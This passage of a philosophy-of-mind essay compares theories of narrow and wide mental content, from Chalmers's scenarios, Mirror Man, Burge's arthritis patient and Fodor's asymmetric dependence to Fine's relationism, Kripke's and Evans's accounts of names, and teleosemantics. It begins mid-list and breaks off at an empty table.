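- If she believes P and believes Q, she tends to believe P\*Q.
- If she believes P\*Q, she tends to believe P.
- If she believes P\*Q, she tends to believe Q.

We can reasonably say that \* means "and". Ana and Tom can each have a symbol that behaves like this even if they disagree about nearly everything else, so we can apply the test to them without mentioning twins or contexts.

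Even this example is open to dispute. Rules of logic specify which inferences are permissible, whereas a conceptual role consists of the inferences a person makes or would make, including bad ones. If Tom often makes mistakes when he is tired, a defender of the view has to say which of his habits give \* its meaning. Some critics also think the view gets the order of explanation backwards. On a standard account, "and" gets its meaning from a truth table, which makes "P and Q" true only when both parts are true, and the three inferences are good because they fit the table.

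The test is much harder to apply to a concept like *water*, because no short list of inferences seems to capture the concept. If nearly all of a person's inferences count, the result is a form of holism, on which hardly any two people share the concept. If only some inferences count, Block needs a principle for choosing them.

### Whether it is content at all

In Stich's lizard example, his ancestor on Earth has a false belief and the ancestor's twin has a true one. If the two beliefs have the same narrow content, that content cannot by itself determine whether either belief is true. But a state that represents the world as being a certain way ought to be true or false depending on how the world is. Block raised this worry about conceptual roles. He treated them as helping to determine content and left open whether they are also a kind of content. Fodor wrote that "only wide contents have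 conditions of satisfaction", though he also said that narrow content can be true or false relative to a context.

That qualification has some merit. The sentence "I am ill" has a meaning, although nobody can judge it true or false without knowing who is speaking. Narrow content might be incomplete in the same way. But then the content Oscar and his twin share would not make them agree about anything, just as Sam and Misha do not agree about anyone's health. Fodor himself later gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

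We can also use Fodor's function to construct truth conditions. For each context, we work out the wide content that the thought would have there and then ask whether that content would be true *in that same context*. Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks that it contains water. His thought is true if he acquired his concept of water from H2O and the beaker contains H2O, or if he acquired it from XYZ and the beaker contains XYZ. It is false if he acquired it from H2O and the beaker contains sulphuric acid. Oscar can know all this without knowing any chemistry. Philosophers call the result a *diagonal proposition*, adapting an idea from Stalnaker. However, a diagonal proposition has a truth value only in contexts where somebody is having the thought. The thought that someone is thinking ought to be false of a lifeless universe, but on this account it is neither true nor false there.

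### Chalmers's scenarios

David Chalmers argues in *The Components of Content* (2002) that narrow content has its own truth conditions. He divides a thought's content into *epistemic* content, which is narrow, and *subjunctive* content, which concerns how things would be in counterfactual situations and can be wide. Epistemic content depends on what a thinker can rule out *a priori*, by reasoning alone. A *scenario* is a complete way the world might be that nobody can rule out a priori. It includes a marked person and time, so that words like "I" and "now" refer to something. A thought's narrow content is how it divides scenarios into those that fit it and those it excludes.

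To find out whether a thought endorses a scenario, the thinker supposes that the scenario is how things actually are, and asks whether she should then accept the thought. If D is a full description of the scenario W, and S is a sentence that expresses the thought T, the test is:

T endorses W if and only if "if D, then S" is a priori

D cannot contain words such as "water", or most names, because their reference varies between Earth and Twin Earth. The table shows how two thoughts divide a pair of scenarios.

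| Thought | Lakes contain H2O | Lakes contain XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| The lakes contain water | endorses | endorses |
| Water is H2O | endorses | excludes |

The answers in the right-hand column are compatible with Putnam's view that XYZ is not water, because they concern a different question. Putnam's view is that, given that our lakes contain H2O, they would not have contained water if they had been full of XYZ instead. Chalmers asks what we should conclude if it turns out that our lakes have been full of XYZ all along, and the natural answer is that water is XYZ.

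Two thoughts have the same narrow content if and only if they endorse exactly the same scenarios. The thoughts that Oscar and Twin Oscar would each express as "the lakes contain water" therefore have the same narrow content. They also have truth conditions, since each is true if it endorses the scenario that actually obtains. When Sam and Misha each think "I am ill", their thoughts have the same narrow content too, because each endorses the scenarios in which the marked person is ill.

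This is the most promising of the tests for comparing different people, because Ana and Tom can each consider the same scenarios and we can compare their answers without imagining Ana with Tom's biography. What people have learned from experience should not affect the result, so Oscar and the chemist may agree after all. The chemist can accept that if the lakes turn out to contain XYZ, then water is XYZ, unless he uses "water" as an abbreviation for "H2O".

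Nobody could read a complete description of a world, so in practice we must rely on judgements about short sketches. Critics doubt that any neutral vocabulary is rich enough to describe every scenario, and it is unclear how to apply the test to animals that cannot reason about hypotheses. Sets of scenarios are also rather coarse. Every scenario is compatible with everything that can be known a priori, so a child's belief that two and two make four gets the same narrow content as a mathematician's belief in a difficult theorem. To separate the two, a defender has to give narrow content some structure beyond the set of scenarios.

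### The case of Mirror Man

In their 2018 book *Narrow Content*, Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue that no kind of narrow content is likely to be theoretically useful. They summarise the argument in *Précis of narrow content* (2020). They begin with *content assignments*, which pair every possible thought with a content. An assignment is narrow if it gives the same content to any two thoughts that are alike in all *qualitative* respects, both in themselves and in how they relate to the rest of the thinker's inner life. A qualitative property does not involve any particular individual, so being square is qualitative but being a certain neuron of Ana's is not.

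It is trivial that some narrow assignments exist, because we could give every thought the same content. The interesting question is whether any of them meets further conditions. A modest condition is that a thought's content, together with the circumstances in which the thought occurs, should determine whether it is true. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne use a series of cases to show how much the "circumstances" would have to include:

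- Two duplicates in the same world sit in identical offices, and each thinks "I am in room 250". Only one of them is right, so the circumstances must include the thinker.
- A woman they call Loop Lady has an inner life that repeats itself for ever. The same thought can be true on one occasion and false on another, so the circumstances must include the time.
- Mirror Man has a perfectly symmetrical brain. He sees what look like two men called Kit, one on each side, and thinks "Kit is human" once in each hemisphere. The Kit on his left is a man and the one on his right is a waxwork, so one thought is true and the other false.

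Mirror Man has two qualitatively alike thoughts at the same time. A narrow assignment must give them the same content, but a world, a thinker and a time are then not enough to give them different truth values. We could add the thought itself to the circumstances. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that this makes the condition too easy to meet, since we could give every thought the same content and let the circumstances alone determine which thoughts are true.

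The case also raises a problem for using narrow content to explain reasoning within a single mind. Mirror Man's left-hand thought follows a priori from itself but not from his right-hand thought. If both thoughts have the same narrow content, that content cannot explain why one inference is valid and the other is not. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use narrow content to explain why Pierre is rational.

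Several philosophers have challenged the Mirror Man case itself. Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that his hemispheres are two thinkers, and others deny that mirror images are qualitatively alike. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have further examples that avoid these objections. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that none of them makes it a refutation of internalism, the view that there is content fixed inside the thinker. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that the book treats thoughts involving words like "I" and "that" in the same way as other thoughts, and that many of its arguments therefore have no bearing on whether content is narrow. Her objection is strongest against the case of room 250. It is less clear that the objection works against Mirror Man, whose thoughts can involve a name.

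Another response is to assign content to a person's whole state of mind instead of to separate thoughts. In a later exchange, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conceded that some of their criticisms of this approach were not decisive, and that Mirror Man would pose no threat to one version of it. They still maintain, in *Reply to Byrne* (2021), that contents of individual thoughts better suit internalists' usual aims. This seems right for comparing beliefs. We might be able to tell from the content of their whole minds whether Ana and Tom have the same view of the world, but not whether they share a belief about water when their views differ.

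In *Narrow Content*, a 2018 review with the same title as the book, Chalmers accepts that Mirror Man defeats a common form of narrow content but denies that the case shows content depends on the environment. He imagines a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy that contains two Kits. Somebody outside the galaxy is observing one Kit, and nobody is observing the other. The thinker thinks of each Kit that somebody is observing him. One thought is true and the other false, but it would be odd to conclude that what they *mean* depends on something outside the galaxy. The thoughts differ because they are about different individuals, whatever qualities those individuals have. Chalmers concludes that content can depend on particular things as well as on qualities, and that those things may be inside the thinker. For example, Mirror Man's left-hand thought might be about whatever causes *this*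 experience, and his right-hand thought about whatever causes *that* one.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call contents of this sort *quasi-narrow*. They object that if each occurrence of a name has its own content, the thought "Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular" may not be a priori, because the name occurs twice. Chalmers answers that both occurrences can belong to one type of inner symbol, and that the content can involve the type. Mirror Man's two names for Kit would belong to different types. This reply requires a way to group a person's inner symbols into types before their contents are settled, which is the task of syntactic theories.

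Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, also defend contents that depend on particular experiences. They argue that the book leaves out internalism's central claim that a thought *represents* its narrow content. An arbitrary assignment that gives every thought the same content meets some of the book's conditions, but nobody thinks that all our thoughts represent the same thing. This is a good answer to the charge that internalism is trivial. To test whether Ana and Tom represent the same content, we still need an account of what makes a state represent one content and not another.

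Quasi-narrow content also has the drawback that duplicates do not share it, as Chalmers acknowledges, whereas narrow content was introduced as something they would share. If Oscar's thought is partly about the cause of his own experience, and Twin Oscar's is partly about the cause of his, the two thoughts have different contents, even though neither content depends on the liquid in the lakes. Chalmers considers such views "internalist enough to be interesting", and they may be for a dispute about whether content depends on the environment. But if we want to say that Oscar and his twin are in the same state for the purposes of psychology, we have to ignore which experience each thought involves and compare only the pattern the two contents share.

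## Sameness of reference

If we compare only the pattern that Oscar's and Twin Oscar's thoughts have in common, we ignore the fact that one man is thinking about H2O and the other about XYZ. Many philosophers refuse to ignore it. On their view, two states can share a content only if they are about the same things. If ref(x) stands for the objects, kinds and properties that x is about, the view is:

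content(x) = content(y) → ref(x) = ref(y)

*Referentialism* is the stronger claim that content consists of reference and nothing else, so two thoughts that attribute the same property to the same thing always have the same content. Wezenberg (2014) writes in *The Content and Nature of Thought* that philosophers generally accept that reference is part of content but disagree about whether anything else is. The two claims need separate treatment because some of the best-known objections refute only referentialism.

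### Ike and chicory

Stich found that stories about distant planets irritated psychologists, so in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* he looked for more ordinary cases. A present-day young American, bored by politics, has picked up a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower. He knows Eisenhower only as "Ike" and remembers that Ike was a military man and a politician, played a lot of golf and tended to muddle his words. In 1880, a young Englishman has by coincidence picked up the same facts about Reginald Angell-James, an imaginary public figure whom people also called Ike, and he would state them in the same words. When friends ask about Ike, each answers that he was some kind of politician who played golf a lot.

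On the narrow causal account, the American and the Englishman express the same belief, since their inner sentences have the same potential interactions. Most people Stich asked said at first that the beliefs were different, because one was about Eisenhower and the other about Angell-James. They were more certain if Angell-James had never played golf, which would make the Englishman's belief false and leave the American's true. On reflection, some could see why a person might say the two men had the same belief, and one informant, a noted psychologist, thought so from the start.

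The surrounding beliefs cannot explain the majority's verdict, because the two men's beliefs about Ike all match. People also readily describe the American as believing that *Eisenhower* was a politician, even though he would deny this if asked, since he has never connected the name with Ike. They describe his belief by the man it is about, not by how he thinks of that man.

Stich's other case depends on a difference between American and British English, which he admits to simplifying. Americans call a bitter, curly-leaved salad vegetable "chicory" and a smooth, tightly packed one "endive", and the British swap the names. John, an American, and Robin, an Englishman, cannot tell the two vegetables apart. Each has heard that "chicory" is bitter, and each turns down a chicory salad at a dinner party for that reason. Stich's informants found this case harder. They were strongly inclined to say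 that John and Robin have different beliefs, and less strongly inclined to say that they have the same one. Americans were happy to say that John believes that chicory is bitter, but they hesitated over Robin. Stich then asked how they would report Robin's belief in Chinese, and nearly everyone chose the Chinese word for endive. After that they were more willing to say in English that Robin believes that endive is bitter.

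These polls were informal, and Stich says he would be uncomfortable resting his case on them, partly because reframing a question can reverse people's judgements. But the question about Chinese is fair, because it removes the coincidence of sound that makes Robin's belief look like John's. Without that coincidence, people judge by which vegetable the belief is about.

### The patient with arthritis

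John can think about chicory even though he could not pick it out in a shop, presumably because he uses the word as other Americans do. Burge (1979) argues in *Individualism and the mental* that people can borrow concepts this way even when they partly misunderstand them. His three-step argument uses the example of a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh.

In the first, the man has many beliefs about his arthritis, most of them true. He has had it for years, it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and he would rather have it than liver cancer. When he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh, the doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, drops the idea, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

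The second step is to imagine the patient living a physically identical life from birth until he first tells the doctor of his fear. He has the same diseases, feels the same pains, and hears and says the same words. The only difference is that the people around him also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In the third step, Burge claims that the patient in the imagined community has no beliefs about arthritis. The word he has learned does not mean arthritis, and it is hard to see where else he could have acquired the notion. Since only his social surroundings differ, the contents of his beliefs must depend on them. This view is *social externalism*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines as the claim that what we believe and intend depends essentially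 on the norms of our social environment.

Burge's argument doesn't depend on hidden chemistry, so it covers far more concepts than Putnam's does. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's essays, *Foundations of Mind*, describes a further difference. Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head suggests that only the outside world distinguishes the twins. Burge thinks the twins' thoughts themselves differ in sense, and that their surroundings help determine which thoughts they have.

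A critic may reply that the patient never believed that he had *arthritis* in his thigh, and was perhaps thinking of a broader ailment that he called by the wrong name. His conversation with the doctor counts against this, because he accepts that he was wrong about his disease. If he had merely used the wrong word, he could have said "that's not what I meant". Michael McKinsey still questions whether the argument shows that the contents of a person's beliefs depend on his linguistic surroundings. There is some reason for doubt, because the third step relies on how we would report the patient's beliefs. We may use the community's terms simply because those are the terms we have, whether or not they match his own way of thinking.

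### Covariation and the disjunction problem

A community's usage can settle what a newcomer's word refers to, but that usage consists of what other people mean by the word. Anyone who explains content by reference therefore needs an account of reference that does not presuppose what anyone means, and causal theories try to supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* introduces them with a point Dennis Stampe made in 1977. If Judy and Trudy are identical twins, a photograph of Judy looks equally like both, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in causing it.

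The simplest theory, which Fodor called the crude causal theory, treats inner symbols in a similar way. It holds that a symbol in a person's head, COW, means *cow* because cows reliably cause it to occur. Philosophers call this kind of link *covariation*. If cows reliably cause a symbol in another person's head, that symbol also means *cow*, whatever its form and whatever its owner believes about cows.

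Suppose that a horse on a dark night triggers COW. We want to say that the thinker has made a mistake. But if COW means whatever reliably causes it, and horses on dark nights reliably cause it, then it means *cow or horse on a dark night* and she is right. Any other apparent mistake would likewise add an item to the meaning, so nobody could ever be mistaken. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because an "or" statement is a disjunction.

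One response is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as daylight. That excludes the horse, but not everything else that triggers COW. The question "Which farm animal gives us milk?" will make most people think of a cow at any time of day. And whenever the sight of a cow causes COW, so does a pattern of light on the retina, though nobody takes the thought to be about that pattern. Other theorists appeal to the symbol's function, which depends on its history.

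### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the observation that horses on dark nights trigger COW only because they look like cows, and cows trigger COW. We can express this in a pair of counterfactuals:

1. If cows did not cause COW, horses on dark nights would not cause it either.
2. If horses on dark nights did not cause COW, cows would not cause it either.

According to Fodor, COW means *cow* if horses would not cause COW unless cows did, but cows would still cause COW if horses did not. The latter seems true because a farmer could learn to recognise horses in the dark, and cows would still make him think of cows. Fodor called this relation *asymmetric dependence*. He added that the dependence must hold now, however the links first arose, since Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate, and nobody thinks that the saliva means food.

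In the chapter *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins argues that no single reading of the two counterfactuals gives both verdicts that Fodor needs. Cummins uses mice and shrews, but his point applies equally to cows and horses. The table shows three changes that would break one or both links.

| What changes | Do cows cause COW? | Do horses on dark nights cause COW? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking like a cow no longer triggers COW | No | No |
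| Horses no longer look like cows in the dark | Yes | No |
| Cows no longer look like cows | No | Yes |

The first counterfactual is true only if we suppose that cows stop causing COW because of the change in the first row. It is false if we suppose the change in the third row instead. The second counterfactual is false only if we use the second row and ignore the first. A defender can stipulate which change goes with which counterfactual, and Cummins admits that he has no conclusive answer. But he objects that the result is a technical equivalence that no longer explains why COW means *cow*.

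Some causes do not work through appearances. An electrode in the right part of the brain could presumably trigger COW whether or not cows did, so the link from the electrode would not depend on the link from cows. Things that people cannot tell apart raise another difficulty. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but for a long time nobody could distinguish them. If jadeite had stopped causing a jeweller's symbol, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. The dependence is then symmetrical, so the theory implies that the symbol means neither mineral. By the same reasoning, Oscar's symbol for water does not mean H2O, which is awkward for a theory meant to explain how he differs from his twin. The obvious repair is to count only the liquid that has actually caused his symbol in the past, but this makes reference depend on history.

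According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have not agreed on any way to separate the causes that determine content from other causes without presupposing the notion of meaning. We therefore cannot yet work out from causal facts alone which of several candidates an unfamiliar symbol refers to, and so whether two such symbols refer to the same thing. This lack of agreement is no reason to doubt that thoughts about cows are about cows.

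### Agreement, correction and learning

If covariation fixes reference, people can think about the same thing without sharing a theory of it. Nobody can see a proton, so a physicist's symbol PROTON is connected to protons through instruments and a good deal of inference. In a passage that Cummins quotes, Fodor argues that only the reliable correlation between protons and PROTON matters, however it comes about. Two physicists who use different instruments and hold incompatible theories can then both be thinking about protons. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) describes Fodor's later attempt, in *The Elm and the Expert*, to reconcile the computational theory of mind with the view that content is nothing more than such causal or lawlike relations to the world.

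This independence from theory is the best reason for tying content to reference. Imagine one chemist who thinks water is an element and another who thinks it is a compound. Unless both are talking about the same stuff, they don't disagree, and experiments can't decide between them. If each chemist's theory determined what he was talking about, each might be right about his own subject. Differences in reference also explain why some quarrels are merely verbal. If John says chicory is bitter and an Englishman says it isn't, they can settle the matter by looking at the vegetables and finding that they had different ones in mind.

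The patient's visit to his doctor shows that learning depends on a common subject. The doctor can correct him only if both are thinking about arthritis. The patient learns something about the disease only if his later beliefs concern the same disease as his earlier ones, since otherwise he would have changed the subject without noticing.

Communication works across even greater differences. Stich imagines telling both Helen Keller and a sighted person that there is a cat in the next room. If both accept the report, we would normally say that they have come to believe the same thing. But only the sighted person could get this belief from a glimpse of the cat, so by the causal standard their beliefs are very different. The obvious similarity is that both beliefs are about a cat and the next room.

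These cases support the claim that people need shared reference in order to agree, correct each other and learn. They do not show that shared reference is enough, or that psychologists need it to explain behaviour. John and Robin both refuse the salad, and we can explain both refusals in the same way without knowing which vegetable was in the bowl. Many defenders of narrow content would accept this, because they hold that beliefs also have wide content.

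### Hesperus and Phosphorus

The classic objection to referentialism comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege. Hesperus is the evening star and Phosphorus is the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. Someone who does not know this may be astonished to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus, though nobody would be astonished to learn that Hesperus is Hesperus. If content consisted only of reference, the two claims would have the same content. The difference also affects what people do. A woman who wants to show her son Phosphorus will set an alarm, but one who wants to show him Hesperus will take him outside after supper.

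Philosophers call examples of this kind *Frege cases*. Grzankowski and Buchanan's *Content Pluralism* gives a more recent one. The American country singer Garth Brooks released a pop album as "Chris Gaines" and toured in disguise to promote it. A fan called Gwen does not realise that Brooks and Gaines are the same man. She believes that Chris Gaines is Canadian and that Garth Brooks is not. On the *Millian* view, named after John Stuart Mill, a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence means. We can then write the content of Gwen's first belief as ⟨Brooks, being Canadian⟩, and the content of her second is the negation of that. Like Pierre, she would believe a contradiction without having made any mistake in reasoning.

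Frege cases also show that communication sometimes requires more than shared reference. In an example modelled on one of Brian Loar's, Gwen and an equally confused friend are chatting about Garth Brooks at a Chris Gaines concert. The friend glances at the stage and says "He looks tired." Gwen misses the glance and assumes he still means Brooks. She forms a belief about the right man, but she has misunderstood her friend.

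None of this refutes the weaker claim that states with the same content must have the same reference. Gwen's thoughts of Gaines and of Brooks have the same reference but seem to differ in content, which is consistent with that claim.

### Thoughts about oneself

Beliefs expressed with "I", "here" or "now" are a more serious problem for the weaker claim. Suppose two candidates each think "I will be the next president." In 1978 Stich found it natural to say that they have the same belief, but by 1983 he reported a strong inclination to say that they have different ones. Our answer seems to depend on our purpose. If two people turn up at a lottery office, each thinking that he has won, we readily explain their behaviour by saying that they believe the same thing. If that is literally true, beliefs with different references can have the same content.

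Stich takes from the philosopher John Perry a case in which two beliefs have the same reference but lead to different behaviour. A man attacked by a bear rolls into a ball and keeps still, as the experts advise, because he believes that he is being attacked. An onlooker also believes that this man is being attacked, and runs for help. Both beliefs attribute the same misfortune to the same person. The onlooker would roll into a ball only if he had the belief he would express by saying "*I* am being attacked."

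A defender of shared reference can insist that the two lottery players share no content and don't agree about anything, any more than Sam and Misha do. But the defender has to say what the players do have in common that explains why both are at the window.

### Vehicles and modes of presentation

The usual answer is that a person always thinks of a thing in some particular way. Frege's followers call these ways *modes of presentation* and make them part of the content. On one version of the view, Gwen's belief that Chris Gaines is Canadian has a content like this, where M<sub>G</sub> is her way of thinking of the man as Gaines and M<sub>C</sub> her way of thinking of the property:

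⟨⟨Brooks, M<sub>G</sub>⟩, ⟨being Canadian, M<sub>C</sub>⟩⟩

If M<sub>B</sub> is her way of thinking of him as Brooks, the belief she rejects has M<sub>B</sub> in place of M<sub>G</sub>. The contents differ, so Gwen is not contradicting herself.

Millians instead place the difference in the vehicle. According to Stainton and Viger's *Review of Concepts* (2000), Fodor held in his book *Concepts* that meaning is information and that what distinguishes concepts of the same things is in the head. On this view, Gwen has two inner symbols, GAINES and BROOKS, with the same content. Mental processes respond to a symbol's form, so nothing leads her to combine the information she has stored under each. Thoughts about oneself also fit this account. The lottery players have symbols that play the same role but refer to different men, while the bear's victim and the onlooker have different symbols for the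 same man.

This works well within one person. But to say what the lottery players have in common, we need an account of when symbols in different people are of the same type. That account is missing, and shared reference will not provide it. Wezenberg regards the problem of typing symbols as a major obstacle for the language of thought.

Including modes of presentation in the content also raises a problem, because people's ways of thinking vary so much. Ana may think of Venus as the bright light over the harbour, and Tom may think of it as the second planet from the sun. If this variation makes a difference to content, Ana and Tom will rarely share a content, and the argument from communication no longer supports the view. Grzankowski and Buchanan find it hard to see how people could assert contents of this kind. When a speaker points at Brooks and says "That guy is American", listeners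 who each think of Brooks differently can apparently understand him.

A referentialist might also regard cases like Gwen's as tolerable exceptions to psychological laws. People who act on their beliefs usually know the identities that matter to them, or their plans would fail more often than they do. Oedipus would then be an unlucky exception. This is a reasonable defence of rough laws of behaviour, but it leaves open what Gwen believes.

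### Fine's relations between representations

In *Semantic Relationism*, Kit Fine looks to the relation between Gwen's thoughts to explain how they differ. His view can be illustrated with "Cicero admires Cicero" and "Cicero admires Tully", which use two names for the same Roman orator. Fine agrees with the Millians that the names, taken one at a time, have the same meaning. But anyone who understands the first sentence takes the admirer and the admired to be the same man, while a person can understand the second without doing so. Fine says that the first sentence represents its objects *as the same*, and he calls the relation between the two uses of the name *coordination*. "Cicero is Tully" says that its objects are the same, and so represents them *to be* the same, but it does not represent them *as* the same.

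When Gwen thinks that Gaines is Canadian and that Brooks is not, her two thoughts are about one man but are not coordinated. They contradict each other only given that Gaines is Brooks, which Gwen does not know. If both thoughts had involved her symbol for Brooks, they would have been coordinated and she would have been irrational. Fine can therefore explain why she is rational without adding modes of presentation to the content of either thought.

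Fine's relationism requires a change to *compositionality*, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. For Fine, a sentence's meaning also depends on relations between the parts that their separate meanings do not determine. Nathan Salmon opposes the view in *Against Semantic Relationism*. He credits Putnam with first explicitly proposing such a view, in 1954, and contends that Frege had already implicitly rejected the idea in 1892. Wezenberg, by contrast, argues that relationism is the only adequate theory of content for a language of thought, because only it solves the problem of sorting symbols into types in every version of Frege's puzzle.

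Sorting symbols across people is harder than Wezenberg's claim suggests. If Tom learns the name "Venus" from Ana, that conversation plausibly coordinates their later thoughts about the planet, however differently they picture it. But suppose Pierre does not know that Londres is London, and a bilingual friend does. Conversations in French coordinate his thoughts about Londres with her thoughts about the city, and conversations in English do the same for his thoughts about London. Yet his own thoughts about Londres and London are not coordinated with each other. Sameness of type cannot work like this, because two states of the same type as a third are of the same type as each other. Stich's bracketed contents failed for the same reason. A relationist can reply that coordination links particular thoughts and was never meant to sort everyone's thoughts into types. But then coordination does not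 provide a content that coordinated thinkers share, and it does not explain what the lottery players have in common, since no conversation need have linked them.

### Two measures of sameness

Grzankowski and Buchanan think the dispute has lasted because both sides are right. They start from the principle, which they expect everyone to accept, that two mental states have the same content if and only if they represent the same things in exactly the same way. They compare it with the principle that two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel. Nobody who understands the principle about lines needs a further theory of what directions are made of. On their view, contents are likewise just devices for keeping track of which states represent alike.

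The phrase "in exactly the same way" has two readings. When Gwen thinks of Chris Gaines, she in one sense represents things as the well-informed fans do, since she attributes a nationality to the same man. In another sense, she represents things as the other confused fans do, and differently from the well-informed ones. The first sense gives us Millian contents and the second Fregean ones. Grzankowski and Buchanan accept both, and conclude that in one sense Gwen believes that Garth Brooks is Canadian and in another she does not.

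In their view, Gwen must have two beliefs rather than one belief with two contents, because how a belief represents is part of what makes it the belief it is. A single brain state makes up both. Together with its relations to Brooks himself, it constitutes a Millian belief, and together with its relations to her other mental states, it constitutes a Fregean one. Readers may find this an odd way to count beliefs. Someone who accepts the two measures could instead say that Gwen has one state that we can classify in two ways, as we can sort the same books by author or by subject.

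Pluralism makes good sense of the chicory case, in which people felt pulled in both directions. But two measures don't cover all the examples. The two candidates' thoughts are about different men, so they don't match on the Millian measure, or on any Fregean measure that keeps the man himself in the content, as the formula for Gwen's belief does. To count their thoughts as the same, we need a third measure that ignores reference, such as sameness of causal role. Grzankowski and Buchanan leave room for further measures. They mention one that requires both the same truth conditions and the same conceptual role, and on that measure two people might never share a content.

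## Sameness of history

If Oscar's symbol for water means H2O because H2O is the liquid that has actually caused it, reference depends on the past. Several philosophers welcome that result, but they appeal to different parts of the past. Saul Kripke considers how a name has passed from speaker to speaker since somebody first gave it to its bearer. Ruth Millikan and others consider what an inner state has done for a creature or its ancestors. In *Seven Puzzles of Thought and How to Solve Them*, Sainsbury and Tye (2012) identify each concept by its origin. Two states can match in one of these respects and differ in the others, so each view needs its own condition for sameness.

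### Chains of speakers

The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In lectures in 1970, Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had really found the proof and that Gödel had stolen it. If "Gödel" meant whoever found the proof, these people would be talking about Schmidt, and their belief would be true. Kripke thought it clear that they would be talking about Gödel and that their belief would be false.

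He explained this by describing how names spread. Parents name a baby and use the name with friends, who use it with others. Each new speaker intends to use the name for whoever the previous speaker used it for. Someone at the far end of the chain can therefore refer to that person, even long after his death, without knowing anything that distinguishes him from other people. The chain continues only if speakers have this intention, so a man who names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" because he likes the sound has started a new chain.

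Kripke's picture of reference suggests two conditions for matching thoughts expressed with names, though he did not offer a theory of when two thoughts have the same content. Such thoughts match in reference if the chains behind the names lead back to the same bearer, and match more closely if the chains lead back to the same act of naming. "Cicero" and "Tully" meet the first condition but presumably not the second. The American's and the Englishman's thoughts about "Ike" meet neither, which fits the majority verdict that the two men had different beliefs.

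Because the chain does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the bearer, people can revise those beliefs drastically and still talk about the same thing. Thomas Kuhn held that scientific terms change meaning when one theory replaces another, and critics worried that the old and new theories would then have no common subject. Kuukkanen says in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2010) that philosophers often take the causal theory to solve this problem. As in Putnam's account of "water", chemists of different periods can refer to the same substance whatever they believe about it.

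Kuukkanen argues that Kuhn successfully challenged this solution, including Putnam's idea that a shared essence links a sample to the rest of its kind. One possible difficulty is that ice and steam are also H2O, but someone who pointed at a glass of water in 1750 and said "water" may not have meant to include them. Neither his gesture nor the later history of the word determines whether he did.

### Madagascar

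An unbroken chain can also lead to the wrong referent. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar", or a word very like it, was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo apparently misunderstood a report from sailors and used the name for the island. He meant to use it as his informants did, and everybody since has learned it from an earlier speaker. On a simple reading of Kripke's picture, people who say that lemurs live in Madagascar are therefore talking about the mainland, though they are plainly talking about the island.

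Kripke replied that speakers today intend to refer to the island, and that this intention overrides the link with the earlier use. That is plausible, but it relies on what speakers have in mind, and the Gödel example was meant to show that what they have in mind can pick out the wrong thing. Evans proposed tracing the information instead of the name, so that a name refers to the main source of the information its users associate with it. For centuries most of what people have believed about "Madagascar" has come from the island, so the name refers to the island. In the Gödel story, the false report about the proof still originates with Gödel, so his name still refers to him.

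On Evans's proposal, reference still depends on history but can change. The proposal also makes sense of what would happen if Oscar moved to Twin Earth, where XYZ would slowly become the source of most of his beliefs about "water". During such a change, information from the old and new sources is mixed, and there may be no definite answer to whether an early reader of Marco Polo and a sailor were thinking of the same place.

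### Functions and error

*Teleosemantic* theories explain content by the functions of inner states or of the systems that produce and use them. The notion of function comes from biology, where a part's function depends on what it did in the organism's ancestors. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts spread through animal populations by pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a part can have a function it cannot perform. For example, a person's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if disease has stopped it from doing so.

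The best argument for teleosemantics is that it allows for error. If a state's function is to occur when there is a cow, a horse on a dark night can trigger it by mistake without becoming part of what it means, which offers a way out of the disjunction problem. A theory based only on present dispositions has more difficulty explaining the error, because the disposition to respond to horses in the dark is as real as the disposition to respond to cows.

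On this kind of theory, two states have the same content if their histories gave them functions that involve the same condition in the world. The states need not have a common ancestor, and remote ancestry doesn't determine their content, because functions change. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that evolved for flight, but flight is no longer their function. For this reason, some philosophers count only recent selection when they assign functions.

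The standard example is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Teleosemantic theories differ on what the resulting state in its visual system represents. Millikan begins with the state's *consumers*, the systems that use it, such as the one that catches prey. She considers the past occasions when those systems helped frogs to survive, and asks what had to be true for the state to be useful. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so on her account the state represents frog food.

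Neander begins with the system that *produces* the state. Frogs' visual systems have never been sensitive to nutrition, so natural selection can have favoured them only for responding to visible features. Neander concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet therefore misrepresents it on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Neander still allows for error, as when a frog with brain damage tries to catch the experimenter's hand. David Papineau thinks there may be no fact about which of these contents the state has in creatures without beliefs and desires.

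### Two frogs with different ancestors

Imagine a frog whose ancestors lived on flies. The table compares its visual state with those of two other frogs.

| The other frog's ancestors | Same content on Millikan's theory? | Same content on Neander's theory? |
|---|---|---|
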